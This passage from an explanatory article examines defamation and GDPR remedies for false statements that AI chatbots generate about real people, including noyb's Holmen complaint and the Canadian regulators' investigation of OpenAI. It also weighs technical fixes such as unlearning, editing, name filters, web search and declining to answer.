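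The company's records might show who received the accusation, but a plaintiff can normally demand them only after her case survives a motion to dismiss. Starbuck's case survived even though he hadn't named either of the two people who he says approached him about the claims. Adams warned that Starbuck may still have difficulty proving who received the statements. Delaware's rules are also unusually lenient. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not just possible, so a plaintiff who can't identify a single reader might fail there.

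The cost of suing is another obstacle. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in Walters's case, and a private person who lost one job offer could easily spend more on a lawsuit than she would recover.

A small business may be better placed, because its customers might mention what they read. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely named it as a defendant in a case brought by the state's attorney general. The attorney general had sued several other solar companies, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). A company this little known has a good argument that it is not a public figure. If a court agrees, the case could show whether negligence is easier to prove against an AI company than actual malice has been. In an early procedural ruling, a federal judge sent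 the case back to the Minnesota courts because Google had missed a deadline.

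## What do privacy laws require when the personal data are invented?

Unlike defamation law, data protection law doesn't require a person to show that somebody else received the false statement. In the European Union, she can complain to a regulator about a statement that only she has seen, and she doesn't have to prove that it harmed her.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes false information, since the GDPR also gives people the right to have errors in their personal data corrected. The false statement "Maren Oldquist was born in Hobro" is therefore personal data about her, just as her real birthplace is.

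The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company that decides why and how to use the data must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

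Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explain in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* that the duty to keep personal data accurate has limits. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate's wrong exam answers are accurate personal data because their purpose is to record how well the candidate did. Which steps are reasonable to ensure accuracy may also depend on the harm an error could do and the cost of preventing it.

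### A birth date and a murder

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Noyb's founder, the activist Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could neither stop ChatGPT from generating inaccurate information nor correct it.

The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that the case was not solely its responsibility. The complaint went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. In late 2025, a year and seven months after the complaint was filed, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending.

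Unlike Schrems, who is well known, Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or been in the news. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said he had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. All of this was false, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025.

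Some of the background was right, however. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. The model may not have learned any of this about him, since it can guess a large Norwegian city from a Norwegian name, and the number of sons may be a coincidence. But those details would make the story more believable to a neighbour.

noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. The complaint concedes that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story now that it can search the web.

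noyb wanted Norway to decide the case, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work. By June 2025 the Irish regulator had nevertheless become the lead authority, and noyb lists the case as pending a year and eight months after filing, in November 2026. A separate Polish complaint, by Łukasz Olejnik, asks for access to his data and for their correction.

### What regulators have said

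The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI had argued that it warns users about errors. In its report of 23 May 2024, the taskforce found such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

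The taskforce also required that people be able to exercise their rights easily. It noted that OpenAI suggests erasure when correction is not technically feasible, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. But it did not set a minimum level of accuracy for models. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, call the taskforce's proposed remedies timid, since disclaimers are already everywhere and people will believe models more as they improve. Later guidance from the Swedish regulator is more practical, recommending retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review, according to Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*.

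The most detailed findings come from outside the EU. In May 2026 four Canadian regulators published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), which covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rules in federal and Alberta law, and in British Columbia's law in some circumstances. Quebec's regulator found no breach, because the province's rule covers only data used to make a decision about someone.

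OpenAI had never measured how accurate these models were about people. It displayed a general warning in small grey type at the bottom of the screen. GPT-3.5 gave no sources that users could check. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when the investigators asked it to confirm.

The regulators did not require perfect accuracy, and they accepted that a wedding speech needs less of it than the assessment of a job application. The federal commissioner treated the accuracy complaint as conditionally resolved after OpenAI described newer safeguards and test results. On PersonQA, OpenAI's models had averaged 41% correct without web access, ranging from 15.5% to 70%. In a newer test of short biographies, GPT-5 in thinking mode had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. That test covers notable people, so it gives little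 assurance to somebody like Holmen.

### Can a prediction be inaccurate in law?

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it uses personal information to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. If accuracy depends on purpose, as in *Nowak*, a company could argue that a plausible falsehood serves this purpose.

The comparison with *Nowak* is weak because the examiners wanted the candidate's own answers, right or wrong, whereas someone who asks for a birthplace wants the correct one. The Canadian regulators also looked at the uses OpenAI allows for ChatGPT, which include asking for a biography. A company that offers a product for finding information can't easily claim that the product's purpose is only to produce likely words.

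In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models contain no personal data, because they hold only fragments of words, such as "Mü" and "ller", and mathematical patterns that no longer refer to anybody. On this view, people have rights over the training data but not over the model.

Binns and Edwards reply that GPT-4 has a single token for "Müller", and that splitting a name into fragments wouldn't matter anyway. A model represents the same surname differently after "Thomas" and after "Gerd", the first names of two famous footballers, so its patterns can be about particular people. The parameters can be personal data even though nobody can read them directly, just as encrypted text is personal data for a company that has the key.

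They concede that some invented statements may not be personal data, which matters a great deal for obscure people. Suppose the training data mention no Mia Müller, but texts about other Mias and other Müllers often involve lying. If a model then generates "Mia Müller has lied", they might agree that the sentence refers to nobody and is not personal data, even if real Mia Müllers exist. This exception could cover much of what models invent about private people.

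The exception applies only if the prompt doesn't single out one person. A user who types a name, a town and an employer has identified somebody, and will read the reply as being about that person regardless of what the model learned. Even a name alone may be enough if it is as distinctive as Arve Hjalmar Holmen. It would also be odd if a company had fewer duties when its model had less information about the person.

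Scholars have also disagreed about whether opinions and inferences can count as inaccurate under the law. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that they can. They define an opinion as an assertion derived by interpreting known facts, which yields new facts that are only probable. "Copenhagen" fits this definition if the model derived it from Maren's nationality and profession, so the accuracy principle would cover it even though it is a guess. "Hobro" is closer to what they call a fiction, a statement with no facts behind it. But a reader will take "Hobro" as a statement of fact, and nobody disputes that such statements can be inaccurate.

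Li and colleagues accept that accuracy is desirable but think regulators rely on it too much. As a model becomes more accurate, people check it less, so the remaining errors may do more damage. This is a particular danger for rarely mentioned people, because users can come to trust a model that is right about famous subjects but makes most of its errors on obscure ones. Among other remedies, they want models to express uncertainty.

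### Correcting a statement that no record contains

OpenAI can't look up Holmen's supposed conviction and delete it, because the story came from parameters that also help the model write about everything else. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that it may be "almost impossible" to guarantee that a particular false statement never returns. A provider has several partial remedies:

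| Method | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Builds a new model without certain documents. | It is very expensive, and an invented statement has no source document to remove. |
| Unlearning | Adjusts an existing model to reduce the influence of certain documents. | It has the same gap, and it makes the model worse at other things. |
| Editing | Changes parameters so that one stated fact replaces another. | It needs a true fact to insert, and it may not stop the next invention. |
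| Name filter | Blocks prompts or replies that contain a name. | It misses other descriptions of the person and blocks her namesakes. |
| Search before answering | Gives the model current pages about the person. | The pages may be missing, wrong or about somebody else. |

Unlearning suits errors that come from real documents. Martin Bernklau's articles probably led Copilot to connect him with the crimes he covered, so reducing their influence on the model might help him. Unlearning would not help Holmen if no document had connected him with a murder.

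Making a model forget documents also scales poorly. Binns and Edwards cite experiments in which the best methods did most of their damage to a model within the first 0.8 million forgotten documents. Google handled about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of the "right to be forgotten". An obscure person should be easier to forget than a celebrity, because fewer documents mention her.

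Editing a model can change tens of thousands of facts, and the changes persist when somebody rewords the question. A provider could insert Svendborg as Maren's birthplace. But no single fact can replace the false claim that Holmen was "convicted of murdering his sons", and a model edited to stop generating that claim might generate one about fraud instead. Editing also puts a true detail about a private person into the model, which that person may not want.

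Filters are simpler. When the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was giving users false reports of his death, he asked OpenAI to erase his data, and by his account the company blocked prompts that mentioned him. He considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete the models. A filter for "Maren Oldquist" would also block questions about a dentist with the same name, but might let through a question about "the Dane who translated those Portuguese novels".

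OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it handles requests involving shared names case by case. It first tries to confirm that the information belongs to the person who is asking, for example through an email address or telephone number. If it can't confirm this, it doesn't correct or block the information. The remedy therefore works better for people with rare names, and people with common names may get none.

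OpenAI can now also block a single detail, such as a wrong birth date, without removing the rest of an answer. That seems to be what Schrems wanted in 2024, but OpenAI described the technique as being for public figures. Other people can ask OpenAI to remove personal data from replies, including when the data are inaccurate, according to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*.

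After a correction request, OpenAI can also steer the model to search the web whenever somebody asks about that person. This should work for Schrems, whose life is well documented. A search for Holmen before 2025 might have found nothing, and models with search often answer even when they should decline.

### When privacy and accuracy conflict

Removing a person's data from training protects their privacy, but it also removes the facts a model would need to describe them correctly. OpenAI now uses a tool that masks identifying details about private people before training. The Canadian regulators accepted that this may reduce the risk of inaccurate output, since a model can't repeat a false rumour that wasn't in its training data.

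Whether masking also reduces invention probably depends on how complete it is. If masking removes every mention of Maren, a model trained to decline questions about unfamiliar names may decline questions about her. If it removes the facts but leaves her name on some title pages, the name may be just familiar enough for the model to answer anyway. This is an inference from research on entity recognition, not a measured effect of masking. A model that seldom declines could still guess even after complete removal.

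Web search can replace invented details about a person with true ones, but these may include facts the person would rather not have gathered in one place. A private person who complains about one false sentence could end up with an up-to-date summary of what the web contains about her. In the Canadian regulators' tests, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it, though the models differ in other ways too, so search may not account for the whole difference.

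### Is declining to answer a way out?

In Holmen's case, an answer such as "I have no reliable information about this person" would have avoided both problems. It contains no personal details or accusations, and the user would have lost very little.

If Maren asks OpenAI to correct her birthplace and it blocks her name instead, the false statement goes away, but so does any mention of her translations. Article 16 gives her a right to correction, and blocking her name is a poor substitute because she needs publishers to find her.

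Declining can also hide facts that other people have good reason to know, such as a councillor's conviction for fraud. OpenAI may refuse removal requests from public figures. It identifies them mainly by a significant online presence, generally a Wikipedia page, so a powerful local official without a page could count as private while a minor athlete who has one could count as public.

Declining one detail at a time would be better. The model could mention Maren's translations and state that it has no information about where she was born. This requires it to distinguish the facts it has from the ones it lacks, not just familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and its internal signals are weakest for individual facts.

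A model's ability to decline when it lacks the answer can matter legally even if it is imperfect, because the GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Some leading models already decline far more often than others in these cases, so a regulator can ask a company whose model still guesses why it has not made a similar improvement.
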